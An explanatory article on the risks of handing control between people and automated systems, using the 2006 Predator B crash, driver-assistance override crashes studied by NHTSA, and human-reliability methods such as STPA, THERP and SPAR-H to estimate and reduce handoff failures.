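# Reducing Critical Unverified Handoffs of Control Between People and Automated Systems

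## What a handoff of control is, and when it is critical and unverified

A handoff transfers control of a function from an automated system to a person, from a person to an automated system, or between two control stations. Cars, aircraft and chemical plants depend on handoffs because designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. In some handoffs, a mistake can cause serious harm before anyone notices it, and the 2006 crash of a remotely piloted aircraft shows most of the ways this happens.

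At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed some ten nautical miles northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft belonged to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, and a pilot from its manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, was flying it from a ground station. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the border agency, describes the sequence of events.

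The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent ran its camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the flying console, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed it and stopped the engine, and the back position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position, which locked the iris.

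When the first console froze, the pilot switched control to the second. The checklist for a frozen console called for him to match the levers first, by pushing the second console's lever forward. He did not consult the checklist and left the lever in the middle. That position had been holding a camera iris still, but when control passed to the second console, it shut off the fuel and the engine stopped.

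The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's head-up display showed no engine data, because a camera operator does not need it, and the ground station used the same warning tone for every fault. A technician in the room heard the tone and thought the satellite link had been lost, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces part of the NTSB's factual report. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, an MIT study by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, adds that the pilot's instructor, who should have been in the room, looked at the controls when he arrived and said they were in the wrong position, but by then it was too late to prevent the crash.

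Control here passed between two consoles with the same man in charge throughout, not from an AI to a person, so the crash is poor evidence about how well people take over from automation. It is still a very good example of an unverified transfer. The transfer itself caused the crash, since the second console was working, as the NTSB confirmed from the telemetry, and the engine was working until the switch.

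### The parts of a handoff

Every handoff has a sender that gives up control, a receiver that gets it, and a trigger that starts it. The receiver also needs the current state of the system, such as its speed, fuel, settings, and any fault in progress. After the moment of release, the sender's inputs no longer have any effect. At Nogales, the sender was the first console, and the receiver was the second console with the pilot now sitting at it. The freeze was the trigger, and the flip of a switch was the release. The problem was that the fuel valve was open and nothing in the design passed that state to the second console.

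That switch is an example of traded control, in which all control passes at one instant. Under shared control, the person and the automation act on the same control at the same time, and the weight given to each can be adjusted. A staged handoff happens in steps, through successive warnings, a gradual shift of control, or both.

Some handoffs are planned. Bainbridge (1983) mentions in *Ironies of Automation* that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they are due to take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. The Nogales pilot had done something similar that night when he relieved a colleague at 3:00 after what he called a normal briefing. That was a change of crew at one console, which is related to the handoffs described here but isn't one of them. Less than an hour later he made an unplanned handoff and, by his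 own account, was in a "hurry".

A handoff may also come with or without notice. A takeover request is a signal from an automated system that a person needs to resume control. The time budget is the time from that request until the system reaches its limit, and the takeover time is the time from the request until the person's first deliberate control input. If the takeover time exceeds the time budget, the system reaches its limit before the person has taken control. Even a takeover within the time budget can be unsafe, because the person's first input may be wrong. An unannounced handoff has no request from which to measure these times, and the person has to notice the need for it without help.

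Handing control to a machine can also go wrong, although it looks easier because a machine does not need waking up. The Nogales pilot did this minutes after the first mistake. Unable to work out why the aircraft was sinking, he deliberately shut down the ground data link so that the aircraft would begin its "lost-link" procedure, an autonomous flight along a preset route. The procedure began with a climb to 15,000 feet, but the engine was off.

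### What makes a handoff critical, and what verifies it

A critical handoff is one whose failure can cause serious harm before anyone can correct it. Whether a handoff is critical depends as much on the time and means available to correct a mistake as on the size of the mistake. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew was flying an Altair, which is very similar to the Nogales aircraft and made by the same manufacturer, when a switch of operating positions cut the fuel and stopped the engine. The crew restarted it. The NTSB judged that the Nogales pilot should have been able to restart his engine too if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had little time and few clues. On battery power, his aircraft shut down its satellite link to save electricity, and it then sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, so it could no longer receive commands.

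A handoff is verified if three checks come before the sender lets go:

- The receiver is ready to take control.
- The receiver's settings match the sender's.
- Both sides agree on who is in control.

The pilot did confirm that the ignition was on at the second console and that the stability system was running. But the procedures required a pilot in each seat during the switch, with the technician standing in as co-pilot, and the agent had left the room and the technician did not step in. The levers did not match. After he moved over, the pilot found it hard to tell whether the second console had also frozen, so it was unclear who or what was in control. Partial checks like these are probably common, and they are easy to mistake for verification.

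"Unverified" describes how people made the handoff, regardless of the outcome. If the agent had happened to leave the lever forward, the engine would have kept running and the flight would have continued, but the handoff would still have been unverified.

The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence, as the probable cause. Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on the design, and argue that a warning and a lockout on mismatched controls could have prevented the crash. The two accounts are compatible, and the NTSB also criticizes the two-function lever in its letter. Still, the Coast Guard case favours the emphasis on design. Two crews made the same mistake, and a checklist protects a crew only if they remember to use it when they have most reason to rush.

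### Who must act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation for road vehicles into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human can drive). Levels 2 to 4 matter most for handoffs, and they differ in who watches the road and who must act when the system reaches its limit. That limit is often the edge of the system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work without help.

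| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, warned or not |
| 3 | The system, inside its operating domain | The person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The system, inside its operating domain | The system |

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. SAE's levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, so a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 in which a car under driver assistance failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and three members of a family died. The official investigation mainly blamed the driver's over-reliance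 and distraction. A critical handoff was due but never happened, because the driver was supposed to notice the trailer and didn't, and nothing prompted the car to hand over control. Many people already drive Level 2 cars. China's industry ministry put their penetration in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

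Level 3 makes the critical handoff part of the design. Inside its operating domain the system does all the driving, and the person may stop watching but must stay able to take over. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, says the person must be qualified to drive and receptive both to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. So even a Level 3 handoff can come without warning, though the person usually gets some notice. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes this notice as the practical difference from Level 2, where the driver may have to act at once.

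At Level 4, safety no longer depends on a person taking over. Someone may still choose to drive, and the car may still reach the end of its operating domain, but if nobody takes over, the system must manage the risk itself.

### Out of the loop, mode confusion and fallback

A person is out of the loop when they have not been controlling or following the process and so lack a current picture of it. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and aims to define it precisely for cars. A driver who steers and watches is in the loop, one who only watches is "on the loop", and one who does not watch is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The paper treats these as points on a continuum. A Level 3 user is out of the loop by design and has to get back in within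 the time budget. Merat and colleagues noted that concrete evidence of harm to drivers' responses was still lacking when they wrote, though aviation research from the 1970s and 1980s had found that pilots taken out of manual control were slower to detect changes in how an aircraft handled.

Mode confusion is a person's false belief about which automatic mode is active or who controls what. Carrigan and colleagues apply the term to the condition lever at Nogales because the pilot did not realize that the lever's iris-lock position would become its fuel-cutoff position. Mode confusion can occur without poor awareness of the surroundings, and vice versa. An attentive driver may believe that lane-keeping is on when it has switched off, and a driver who knows which mode is active may not know what the traffic is doing. A takeover request can therefore end the confusion about who should be driving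 and still leave the driver unaware of the traffic.

Fallback is what the system does if a handoff fails, such as slowing to a stop in a safe place. (SAE uses the word more broadly, to include a person taking over at Level 3.) The Predator's fallback was the lost-link route, which failed because it needed the engine that the bad handoff had stopped. The restart system could not help because it needed the satellite link, which the aircraft had shut down when the engine stopped. A fallback is of little use if the failure that calls for it also disables it. The NTSB found that even with a working engine, the aircraft could not land by itself and would circle until it ran out of fuel unless someone restored the link.

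Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable instead. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the process should not be built. Regulators have begun to make fallback a legal requirement for cars. China's GB 44721-2026 takes effect in July 2027. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) describes it as the country's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Global Times reports that it sets requirements for when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk strategy.

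### The claim, and the objection to it

The claim under test is that fewer and simpler handoffs make a system more reliable. If a system makes *n* critical handoffs a year and each fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *n* × *p* a year. Fewer handoffs lower *n*, and simpler ones, with less state to pass across and fewer settings to match, should lower *p*.

Simplifying a handoff has to mean reducing the number of things that can be wrong at the moment of release, which may have little to do with how many actions the operator takes. The Nogales switch was very simple to perform. The two consoles were nearly identical, which made the swap quick but also hid the fact that one lever did different things on each.

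The main objection is that people do rare handoffs worse, so the failure rate *p* rises as the number of handoffs *n* falls. In a hypothetical system, 100 handoffs a year with a failure rate of one in 1,000 give 0.1 expected failures. Cutting them to ten lowers that to 0.01 if nothing else changes. But if lack of practice raises the failure rate to one in 50, those ten handoffs give 0.2 expected failures, twice as many as before.

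Bainbridge was the first to state this objection in full. She argues that manual skill fades without use, starting with the fine sense of timing, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge is harder to retrieve the less often a person uses it. An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks a working picture of its present state, and that picture takes time to build. Yet an operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, and calls this perhaps the final irony. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem bigger, to the human factors field itself.

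The evidence from the Nogales crash is mixed, because handoffs can be common in a system but rare for the person who has to make the next one. The NTSB counted nine console freezes in the three months before the crash, including two that day, and found that the operators had come to accept them as routine. Yet this pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, but its console has no condition lever. His training record did not specify which emergency procedures he had practised.

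Bainbridge also reasons from what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, and did not measure how failure rates change as handoffs become rarer. She suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. If these remedies work, a system can have few handoffs in service and still have well-practised people to make them. The objection then applies most strongly to designers who cut practice along with handoffs.

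## Listing the handoffs and estimating the risk each one adds

The expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, depends on an accurate count of handoffs. A count taken from the manual will probably be too low, because designers may not know about handoffs they didn't intend, such as one a driver triggers by flinching. An inventory lists every handoff a system can make, intended or not, with enough detail about each to estimate how often it will fail.

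### Making the inventory

Listing the handoffs takes four steps: list the functions, mark who controls each one in every mode, draw every change of controller, and look for changes missing from the manual. A car with driver assistance is a convenient example because it has few functions. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The first two steps produce a small table.

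| Mode | Steering | Speed | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Cruise control only | Driver | Car | Driver |
| Autopilot | Car | Car | Driver |

Any move between two rows is a handoff. Each mode could lead to any of the others, so *m* modes allow up to *m*(*m* − 1) moves, which is six for three modes and 90 for ten. A real design will rule some of these out, but it is safer to draw every move and strike out the impossible ones after checking the software than to leave them out from the start.

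Each handoff then needs a list of its triggers. A driver can leave Autopilot by pressing a button or tapping the brake, and the system can also quit on reaching a limit. These triggers should have separate entries because the driver's readiness differs. For example, a driver whose foot brushed the brake may not know that they have control, while one who pressed the button to take it does. Each entry should also give the state that must be transferred, the signal the receiver gets, the time available, roughly how often the handoff happens, and the fallback, which probably doesn't exist if nobody can name it.

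Users are a good source for the fourth step. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, and some of them described handoffs they had never meant to make. One man said that most of his were accidental, because he would tap the brake by reflex going into a corner and switch the system off. He had also learned to rest his elbow on the armrest to keep a constant pressure on the wheel. The car needed some pressure as a sign that he was there, but a firm grab counted as taking over.

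Other owners said that their cars handed back control abruptly. One woman said this happened at construction sites where the lane markings disappeared. The man with the armrest said it happened on back roads when his car couldn't see around a right-angle bend, and another man said it happened in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. A fourth owner, however, said that her car's system had never disengaged without a reason. These accounts don't really conflict, because a handoff can have a clear cause and still come at a bad moment.

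The inventory should also include handoffs that ought to happen but don't. One owner told Perry and Ammari about a construction site where the painted line ran under a concrete barrier. He said he grabbed the wheel and steered away because he saw the line, and he didn't mention a warning from the car.

Interviews can show that a handoff exists, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Twelve of the 16 owners drove Teslas, and Perry and Ammari recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, so the group is not typical of drivers. The cars' logs would be much better evidence of frequency. Only one owner shared hers, and she could get them only because she lived in California, where privacy rules gave her the right to request them.

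Crash investigations are another source. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 111 in which the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident, or without knowing it, while the cruise control stayed on. Typically the driver turned the wheel hard enough to trigger a manual override, and the car held its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes because they were unrelated, were another vehicle's fault or were too poorly documented. The accidental overrides make up about 24 percent of the remaining 467.

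In the table, this handoff is the move from Autopilot to cruise control only. It is partial, since steering passes to the driver while the car still controls speed. It can also be silent, meaning that the driver doesn't notice it, because the car is still doing part of the driving. An analyst could easily miss it for the same reason. A driver who feels the speed holding steady can reasonably believe that Autopilot is still on, which is mode confusion.

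Rival systems that NHTSA tested responded to the same push on the wheel by suspending lane centring while the driver steered and then resuming it automatically. This removes most of the danger of an accidental override, but it adds a handoff from the driver back to the car. That handoff needs its own entry in the inventory because a driver who meant to take over for good could find the car steering again.

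Some handoffs are only nominal because they leave the person too little time to do anything useful. TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash* quotes an earlier NHTSA report on sixteen crashes involving emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. The quoted passage gives no reason for the timing, though the headline could suggest a deliberate trick. For the inventory, the reason matters less than how little time the driver had.

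### Finding the ways each handoff can fail

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who commands what and what feedback returns. The analyst then takes each command, or "control action", and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

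- It does not happen when it should.
- It happens when it should not.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last step is to look for causes of each unsafe action.

All four apply to the handoff of steering from car to driver. The car that followed a line under a barrier should have handed over steering but apparently didn't. The car with the flinching driver handed over steering when it should not have. In the sixteen crashes, the handoff came too late. In the 111 accidental overrides, it stopped halfway, because the driver took over steering but not speed. All of these can happen without anything breaking. An override threshold can work as designed every time a driver flinches, so an analysis that starts from broken parts may not find the problem.

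In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald applied STPA to handoffs between operators and AI in nuclear plants. They use a five-level scale of reactor automation that differs from SAE's levels for cars. On their scale, handoffs matter at Level 3, where operator and machine share control, and at Level 4, where the machine controls the process under constant human supervision.

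The analysis identifies seven control actions. The operator and the machine each watch for "fallback triggers", which are signs that control should change hands, such as a fault or a breached safety margin. The machine can request a takeover, and the operator can ask for control back. The operator can take control or pass it to the machine, and the machine can take control from the operator. The analysis covers many possible failures, including the one car designers tend to worry about most, a driver not responding to a takeover request.

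Some of the unsafe behaviours they list would be easy to overlook. A machine may stop checking itself for faults before the takeover has finished, which can leave a period when nobody is watching. An operator may keep watching for a trigger that has already appeared instead of acting on it. An operator may also keep control through a phase that only the machine can handle safely, so refusing to hand over can be as dangerous as a bad takeover. The causes they suggest include failed sensors, gaps in the AI's training data, too much or too little trust in the automation, and a display that is badly designed or switched off.

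Mascherona and colleagues also mention a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete transfer of control-rod control from automatic to manual led to excessive reactor power, which rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The case shows that a bad handoff can endanger a reactor, but not how often handoffs go bad. They describe the takeover phase as "highly risky", but the only work they cite for this is one by Seth Baum with a title that refers to "takeover catastrophe from large language models", which appears to mean takeover in a quite different sense. Their list of failure modes is still useful because it doesn't depend on that claim, but it contains no probabilities.

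### Estimating how often people will fail

Human reliability analysis is a way to estimate those probabilities. Its classic method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the NRC, explains how to use it.

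The analyst breaks a job into subtasks, draws them as a branching tree, and takes a nominal error probability for each subtask from the handbook's tables. The analyst multiplies that probability by as much as ten to allow for stress, the type of task and inexperience, and raises it again if an earlier mistake would make this one more likely. To get the failure probability for the job, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch that ends in failure, then adds the results. Finally, the analyst varies the inputs within reason to see how much the result changes. Kelly and Boring warn that people often misapply THERP by assigning a single number to the whole job. For a takeover, that would mean one guess for "driver resumes control" instead of separate figures for noticing the request, understanding the traffic and steering.

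SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method based on THERP. A diagnosis starts with an error probability of 1 in 100 and an action with 1 in 1,000. The analyst then multiplies by factors for eight influences: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and work processes. Barely adequate time multiplies the probability by ten, and extra time divides it by ten. If the time is inadequate, the probability is 1. In Kelly and Boring's example, a crew restoring a plant's service water with just enough time, high stress and high complexity has an error probability of 1 in 10, a hundred times the starting value.

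A takeover requires both a diagnosis and an action, so SPAR-H would give it a starting error probability of about 1.1 percent. If the analyst judges the time for both to be barely adequate, that rises to 11 percent. For a handoff less than a second before impact, it would be 100 percent for any driver. A single judgement about time can therefore change the estimate tenfold, which is a larger effect than cutting ten handoffs to four.

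The data behind these figures are old and come from other kinds of work. Kelly and Boring trace THERP's numbers to reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates, and SPAR-H takes its numbers from THERP. They say that THERP does at least as well as any other technique when validated, but they wrote that in 2009, long before cars like the ones Perry and Ammari asked about were on the road.

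Newer methods fit handoffs better. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and most of these clearly correspond to part of a takeover. The NRC has also gathered broader evidence to support this family of methods, from simulators, laboratory experiments, industries other than nuclear power and further expert judgement, but this evidence still describes only people.

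With an AI system, the sender can fail too. THERP and SPAR-H do not cover that, so analysts have to estimate separately how often the AI fails to recognize its own limit or disengages unnecessarily. These failures differ from human slips. Software that misreads one faded lane marking will tend to misread others like it, so its failure rate depends heavily on which roads people drive. The rate can also change suddenly, and an estimate made for one software version may not hold for the next. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees spoke of "the latest bout" of unexplained braking, and Perry and Ammari suggest that such bouts may follow software updates.

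Field data should help, but they usually lack a denominator, the total number of handoffs. NHTSA's 111 crashes do not include overrides that drivers noticed and corrected, because no crash followed. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

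The estimates are better for ranking handoffs than for predicting accidents. A tenfold difference between two handoffs may be meaningful if the same analyst rated both in the same way, but a single estimate, such as a 1.1 percent failure rate, means very little by itself.

### The chance of at least one uncaught failure

Suppose that each handoff fails with probability *p*, and that someone or something catches a share *c* of the failures in time to prevent harm. A single handoff then produces an uncaught failure with probability *p*(1 − *c*), and it avoids one with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *c*). If the handoffs are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* of them avoid an uncaught failure is that last figure raised to the power *n*. The chance of at least one uncaught failure is what remains:

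*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

| Number of handoffs | Failure chance of each | Share caught in time | Chance of at least one uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | None | 9.6% |
| 4 | 1% | None | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3% | None | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 90% | 1.2% |

If nothing else changes, cutting ten unchecked handoffs to four reduces the risk by more than half. Keeping all ten and catching nine failures in ten reduces it considerably more. But if the four remaining handoffs are rare and people fail at each of them 3 percent of the time, the total risk is higher than it was with the original ten.

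Four handoffs that each fail with probability *p* carry the same total risk as ten that each fail 1 percent of the time when (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.99¹⁰, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.99^2.5, or about 2.5 percent. When probabilities are small, *P* is close to *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*), so going from ten handoffs to four lowers the total risk as long as each one becomes less than about 2.5 times (10 ÷ 4) as likely to fail. The same ratio applies when checks catch 90 percent of failures, as long as they catch the same share before and after the cut. Experiments are needed to find out whether people get that much worse at handoffs when handoffs are rare.

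Real handoffs won't all have the same *p* and *c*, so the exact formula multiplies the separate terms, 1 − *p*(1 − *c*), for all the handoffs and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose that nine handoffs each have a 0.5 percent chance of an uncaught failure and a tenth has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one uncaught failure is then 9.2 percent. Removing the riskiest handoff lowers it to 4.4 percent, while removing five of the others lowers it only to 6.9 percent. A designer who counts handoffs without rating them could easily remove the wrong ones.

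The risk a handoff adds also depends on how often it happens. An accidental brake tap that happens every day and ends badly once in 10,000 times adds about a 3.6 percent chance of a bad outcome each year. A yearly handoff that ends badly once in 50 times adds 2 percent, though it would probably get more attention in a design review.

### When haste causes both the error and the missed check

The formula multiplies the chance of an error by the chance that the check misses it. If each chance is a single average, the result is right only when the two are independent, and often they aren't. At Nogales, hurry helps to explain both the mismatched lever and the skipped checklist that would have caught it.

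Another illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that people are in a hurry in one handoff out of ten. When hurried, they fail 5.5 percent of the time and the check misses 55 percent of their failures. When calm, they fail 0.5 percent of the time and the check misses 5 percent. Averaged over all handoffs, the failure rate is 1 percent and the check's miss rate is 10 percent, as in the third row of the table above. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.1 percent chance of an uncaught failure per handoff, but the actual chance is 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.55 for hurried handoffs plus 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.05 for calm ones, or 0.325 percent. Over ten handoffs the total risk is 3.2 percent instead of 1.0 percent, and the hurried handoffs account for 93 percent of it.

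An analyst who measured *p* and *c* perfectly but separately would still get an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three. To correct this, the analyst can rate hurried and calm handoffs as separate entries, or measure how often the error and the missed check happen together.

Kelly and Boring distinguish two kinds of dependence between tasks. In direct dependence, the outcome of one task affects the next. A mistake may make a person anxious and more likely to fail again, or it may set off an alarm that makes them more careful. In indirect dependence, an outside influence changes the relationship between the tasks. They add that stress may just make every task harder, which an analyst can handle by assigning each task a higher error rate. Stress creates dependence when it also changes how people behave across tasks, as when a stressed crew defers its decisions to a supervisor. A crew that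 drops its checks whenever time is short seems to be a similar case.

THERP has five levels of dependence. If a check would miss a failure with probability *k* when independent of the original error, the low level raises that to (1 + 19*k*)/20, the moderate level to (1 + 6*k*)/7 and the high level to (1 + *k*)/2. With complete dependence, the check always misses. For ten handoffs that each fail 1 percent of the time, and a check that would catch 90 percent of the failures if it were independent, the levels give these results:

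| Dependence between error and check | Share of failures caught | Chance of at least one uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 1.0% |
| Low | 85.5% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 77% | 2.3% |
| High | 45% | 5.4% |
| Complete | None | 9.6% |

Choosing a level is mostly guesswork. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the weights in these equations never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

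Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the mistakes of student operators on a reactor simulator, because professionals rarely made errors on it. The eight pairs of actions they list have a dependence of between 20 and 100 percent, compared with 5, 14 and 50 percent for THERP's low, moderate and high levels. These results, which they call preliminary, are weak evidence that THERP underestimates dependence, because each estimate rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. Every pair listed also had at least one double failure, so the list leaves out the pairs most likely to show no dependence.

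Dependence between the two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when they took place in different areas of the display. If that finding holds up, a check made on a separate screen might catch more than a second look at the same one.

The NRC's model replaces the choice among five levels with a more specific analysis. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the context of the next action and which influences on performance it affects. This takes more work, but the analyst must explain why the two failures would occur together.

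Analysts can also set a minimum probability of failure as a crude safeguard against estimates that are too low. For the first screening of a reactor crew's actions after an accident begins, Kelly and Boring give a minimum of 0.1 for any one human failure and 0.05 for several failures in sequence. In the worked example where checks catch 90 percent of errors, the combined chance of an error and a missed check was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the 0.05 minimum. If each of ten handoffs had a 0.05 chance of an uncaught failure, the chance of at least one would be 40 percent. That is far too pessimistic for a forecast, and Kelly and Boring don't intend it as one. The minimum keeps a handoff on the list until somebody has a good argument for a lower number.

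Failures of different handoffs can also depend on each other, which can lower *P* rather than raise it. If a single fault that occurs 1 percent of the time makes all ten handoffs fail together, the chance of at least one failure is 1 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if the failures were independent. *P* would look reassuring even though every handoff fails when the fault occurs, so it is worth calculating the expected number of failures as well.

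### Fallback, and how much risk to accept

Noticing a failed handoff prevents harm only if there is something safe to do next. The share *c* is therefore the chance that someone or something detects the failure in time, multiplied by the chance that the fallback then works. If each is 90 percent, *c* is 81 percent, and the risk over ten handoffs is 1.9 percent, almost double the earlier figure. An analyst who counts every alarm as a catch will underestimate the risk. In the accidental overrides that NHTSA studied, the driver would usually have had less than five seconds to notice a warning and make a correction. The rival systems' automatic return to lane centring works as a fallback even if the driver notices nothing.

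The remaining step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Mascherona and colleagues argue that this is the essential test for high levels of automation in nuclear plants, and that a plant should pass it before an AI and an operator share control of a hazardous process. They start from the British legal standard that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever runs the plant must show that every reasonably practicable precaution is in place and that the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The standard itself does not require a number. But a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high, so they add that it must be at least tolerable. Analysts normally show this by comparing calculated probabilities with fixed targets.

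They propose four steps:

1. Find the causes of bad handoffs in the particular plant, and deal with them.
2. Apply established good practice, including industry standards.
3. Add safety margins and layers of defence against causes that nobody has found.
4. If required, model the control function and calculate its probability of failure.

This order suits the available evidence because the first three steps can reduce risk without a reliable value for *p*. The paper also defines risk as uncertainty in achieving control of a hazard. By that definition, a low probability calculated from poor data does not mean low risk, which seems right for AI systems at present.

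Mascherona and colleagues rule out fully autonomous operation at the start and assume that a person will always share or supervise control. That assumption is bound to make handoffs a central problem, but they leave a gap in their argument by not comparing the risk of handoffs with the risk of a design that needs none. They acknowledge that there may be other criteria for high automation besides this one.

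They also have not yet applied the four steps to an actual plant. They suggest starting with automated reactor start-up, since it needs both automation and human oversight. It would be a sensible choice because at least some error data for the fourth step already exist, from the mistakes Yang and Park's student operators made during a simulated start-up.

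## Removing and simplifying handoffs

Once an inventory identifies the riskiest handoffs, the designer can ask which ones the system doesn't need. There are at least five ways to remove a handoff. Each has drawbacks, and some only move the risk to another part of the system.

### Ways to remove a handoff, and what they cost

BMW sold a Level 3 system called Personal Pilot L3 on its 7 Series from 2024 to 2026. It let drivers look away from the traffic at up to 60 km/h on motorways and similar roads. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that the system did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C. Each of these conditions triggers a handoff to the driver, as does the end of a traffic jam, when the cars ahead speed up past 60 km/h.

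One remedy is to widen the operating domain, so that the car reaches its limits less often. Mercedes-Benz did this with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, by raising the maximum speed from 60 km/h at launch to 95 km/h later. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that at that speed the computer had no capacity left, even for another 5 km/h, so going any faster would take new hardware. Developing a Level 3 system for highways can also cost up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that can work even on city streets, according to a McKinsey survey cited in a Reuters report in TimesLIVE.

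A wider domain also changes the handoffs that remain. A car covers 17 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36 metres at 130 km/h, so a slow takeover uses more road at the higher speed. The driver has probably been out of the loop for longer and has had less practice at taking over. Widening the domain therefore lowers *n* but may raise *p*.

Another option is to let the automation finish the job or stop safely by itself, as a Level 4 system must. The car may still ask the driver to take over at the end of the motorway, but the handoff is no longer critical, because if the driver is asleep, the car can park somewhere safe and wait. This requires a car that can handle its own faults without help. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors (GM) is developing an eyes-off system for the Escalade IQ, and that its test vehicles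 carry backup steering, braking and 12-volt power, as well as cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters that a Level 3 system already has to do something similar to a Level 4 system. It must recognize that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over, which he estimated would take at least six seconds and "probably much more". He thinks it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful. His argument is good, but it probably understates the gap between the two levels, because a car that can hold its lane for ten seconds while a driver puts down a laptop may still be unable to find a safe place to stop in a tunnel.

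Designers can also keep the person in control throughout, with automation that only advises or warns. This is the only one of the five options that keeps the person's skills in practice, but it gives up most of what people want from automation. A Level 2 car fits this description only nominally, because the steering still passes back and forth between driver and car, as it did in the accidental overrides that NHTSA counted. The Level 2 system that BMW now sells on its iX3 can stop at a red light and set off again on green, but the car stays stopped if a camera detects that the driver isn't watching the road.

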